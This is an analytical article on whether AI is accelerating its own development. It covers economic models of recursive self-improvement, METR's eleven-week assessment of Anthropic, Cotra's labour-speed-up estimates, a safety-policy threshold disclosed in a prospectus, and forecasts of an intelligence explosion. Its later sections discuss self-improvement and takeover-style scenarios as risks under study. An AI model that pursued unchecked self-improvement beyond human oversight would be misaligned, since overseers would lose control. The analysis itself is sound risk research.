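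People also judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion and decide when to give up on an approach. A researcher who trusts a weak result may abandon a good idea or keep working on a bad one, and the agents in the shadow evaluations made both mistakes.

These results don't show that language models will never be able to judge research. In mathematics their failure rate has fallen very quickly, and several problems Astra could not solve in September had solutions by the end of October. There is no such record for research judgement, because nobody has yet published results from several generations of models on the same open-ended questions. There are some signs of progress. The papers Opus 4.8 wrote without reasoning were, in the researchers' view, too poor to send to the reviewers, while those it wrote with reasoning were at least worth reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol also chose better data. These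 improvements make a fixed limit less plausible, but they are too small and too few to show how fast the failure rate is falling. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

Reinforcement learning would need a verifier for judgement in order to teach it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might serve, since the agents' own reviewers consistently rejected their papers. But a verifier's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts good work than bad. The experiment produced only bad papers, so a program that rejected everything would have done equally well, and the results cannot show whether these reviewers would recognise a good paper.

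## How strong the feedback loop is

Models can speed up AI research even if people still supply the judgement. Self-improvement depends on how much each improvement in the models speeds up the next one. Economists have a simple model of this, and in November 2026 an outside organisation published measurements from inside Anthropic.

### When progress speeds up

Let A be the level of AI software, defined so that when A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given quality. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

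They start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the growth rate of A is proportional to

L^λ · A^(−β)

where L is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

If L stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Companies have avoided this so far by adding people and computers. Suppose that AI does the research and L rises in proportion to A, for instance because doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it increases only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%. If the values are swapped, each doubling lowers it by 13%. Progress could therefore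 slow even in a laboratory with no human researchers, a possibility that Good overlooked in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

Nobody can measure λ and β directly, but when growth is steady, their ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how much all the software used in training improves each year, 3.5 times and 10 times. If research effort triples every year, these give ratios of about 1.1 and 2.1. But effort includes researchers, computers for experiments and computers for running AI agents, and no public data exist on how much the companies spend on computers for agents.

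### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A simple way to include this is to replace L with √(L × E), where E is the computing power available for experiments. If AI raises L in proportion to A while E stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ/2 − β), so it rises only if λ is more than twice β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 7%, although growth accelerated with the same values when research needed only effort.

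This formula still assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra AI researchers will add nothing once the computers are fully in use. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate how far labour can replace experiments as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training.

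E doesn't have to stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue that a company can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already, but expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much computing power, so it becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved stage used no computing power, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

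### Two estimates from before METR's report

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself, without growth in staff or computing power, only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, increases of 9% multiply productivity by 2.4, while increases of 15% multiply it by 4.

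By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is still enough to more than double the effect of outside improvements. An outside improvement worth one point leads to another 0.6 points through faster research, those lead to a further 0.36, and so on, until the total reaches 2.5 points. In general, a loop with strength s multiplies the effect of outside improvements by 1/(1 − s). If staff and computing power keep growing steadily, it multiplies the long-run growth rate of software by the same factor.

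| Strength of the loop (s) | Long-run growth of software, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Growth keeps accelerating |

Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as back-of-the-envelope. They say the feedback loop has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

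Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He also emphasised how much help models need with real research. According to OpenAI's data, its models completed 86% of internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, without human intervention. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes, and the figure for July was no higher than for January to July as a whole.

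By contrast, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 80% of its coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam concludes that benchmarks make models look at least ten times as capable of independent research as they are. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, so some gap is to be expected. His figures are good evidence that models could not yet run a laboratory alone, because uncaught mistakes add up over a long series of tasks. But a model that needs frequent correction can still save its supervisor a lot of time, so the figures are much weaker evidence of how fast a laboratory with human staff can work.

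### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training statistics, employee surveys and records of how much code people had merged. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

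METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project believed that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

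According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the estimate depends partly on three models that finished training between July and October and that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The first explanation would account for the whole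 difference only if Anthropic's true earlier rate of progress was about 36% higher than the measured rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As Luisa Rodriguez summarises the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it in late 2025 but do not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, rather than 1.9 times.

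These results supersede Anthropic's earlier statements, in which the company did not claim a doubling. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and later reported 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. The rising estimates do not prove that progress sped up further during the autumn, because METR also had data from newer models.

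The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are among the figures Cunningham and colleagues most want the companies to publish. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

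Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

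### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has four steps, each with its own assumption.

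She first assumes that AI has roughly doubled progress. That is somewhat more than METR's figures imply, since METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Cotra next treats capabilities as the product of software and training compute, so their growth rates add up. If each normally contributes half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must supply the whole increase by improving three times as fast. If software normally contributes two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

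She then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important for improving software, as in the formula with √(L × E). Since experiment compute has not sped up to match, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace then requires more and more labour, while the number of human researchers grows about as fast as before. Cotra guesses that after several months, researchers would have to do everything about ten times faster to keep up, including thinking and talking to each other. Ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

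The third step affects the answer most. The table shows how much faster labour would have to become for different shares of the work of improving software.

| Labour's share | Software improves twice as fast | Software improves three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One half | 4 times | 9 times |
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

The estimate also depends on the first step. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and software normally contributes half of it, software must improve 1.8 times as fast, and squaring that gives a factor of about 3 instead of 9. Cotra says that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten. She shows convincingly that the speed-up for researchers must be larger than the speed-up in progress, as long as labour is only one of several inputs, but she doesn't establish how much larger.

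### Doubts about the measurements

Cotra finds it encouraging that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. An employee who finishes a piece of code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for an experiment.

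People's estimates of how much AI helps them also differ widely depending on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants believed AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Records of code avoid the problem of self-reports but have other problems. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

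METR's central estimate does not depend on any of these figures, since it comes from benchmark scores. Its weakness is that the benchmarks consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on these may be faster than on tasks without a clear standard of success, and Chan and Huamani report that METR gives this as one reason it may be overstating the acceleration. METR also suggests that it may be understating the acceleration, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

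The feedback loop could continue even if only gradable skills improved. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most other work requires. If making training more efficient takes only narrow capabilities, those capabilities could improve at an accelerating rate while the models' usefulness to a lawyer or a nurse kept improving at the old rate. The loop would stall, however, if better algorithms eventually depended on choices that no program can grade.

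Another uncertainty is how much computing power a company uses to run its agents. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a laboratory can get more research done by running more copies of the same model for longer. That is a real contribution from AI, but it does not mean the models have become better researchers. If each gain requires several times as many chips, the loop will depend on how fast the company can buy them. METR saw no evidence that training compute, experiment compute, data or a lack of new algorithms would seriously limit progress in the next twelve months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times during the project.

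### A threshold in a prospectus

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. If the company reaches it, it plans to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its own research more closely. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

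Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also addressed the question in its filings with the American stock-market regulator. In an amended prospectus, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that only a day earlier Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it assessed that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also takes later models into account.

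Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving themselves, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, an otherwise scathing article by Tech Trenches, acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. The shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. He wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay.

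### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. Zvi thinks progress is already several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement.

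Such forecasts deserve some attention because the recent surprises have been toward faster progress. According to Zvi, the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a doubled rate of progress is not an "intelligence explosion" as Cunningham and colleagues use the term, because they use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. Even a self-sustaining acceleration, which is a weaker notion, requires progress to keep speeding up without more people or computers.

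A single measurement of speed can't show whether that is happening. If software normally contributes half of all progress, as assumed earlier, doubling the overall rate requires software to improve three times as fast. A loop with a strength of two thirds would produce that threefold increase in the long run. Progress would settle at the new rate and stay there as long as staff and computing power kept growing as before. METR's result is therefore fairly consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6, even though only METR's seems to suggest an explosion and the other seems to be a reason to doubt one.

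The result is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate. On the same assumptions, a loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up overall progress by no more than about 13% in the long run. Naam could reply that the past year's pace was temporary, because coding agents made many easy improvements possible and progress will slow once companies have made them. One year of data is not enough to rule this out. If he is right, the rate of progress should fall back during 2027, while a loop strong enough to sustain itself would push it well above two. METR says there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, but the details are not public.

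*AI 2027* and its critics also tend to mean different things by AI improving "itself". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite its own code, and can take place in a research organisation made up of people, agents, automated tests and computers. At Anthropic, the "self" that improves is the whole company. However, greater participation by AI is not enough to show that the process is sustained, because each round of improvements also has to make the next round easier.

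### What a faster laboratory shows about reasoning

METR's interviews support Dean Ball's view that the evidence so far points to weak rather than strong recursion. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

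Models could speed up research tenfold without having any research judgement. A researcher might spend five hours of a fifty-hour week deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and the rest writing code and running experiments. If AI did the rest instantly, she could do a week's work in five hours while still making every decision herself.

The acceleration is strong evidence against the claim that language models are too limited to contribute much to their own improvement, but it cannot show that they could continue without the researcher. To become twenty times as productive, she would have to spend two and a half hours on the decisions that used to take five. She could rush them or leave some of them to the model. If she left some to the model, the quality of the company's next models would begin to depend on how well it makes those decisions.
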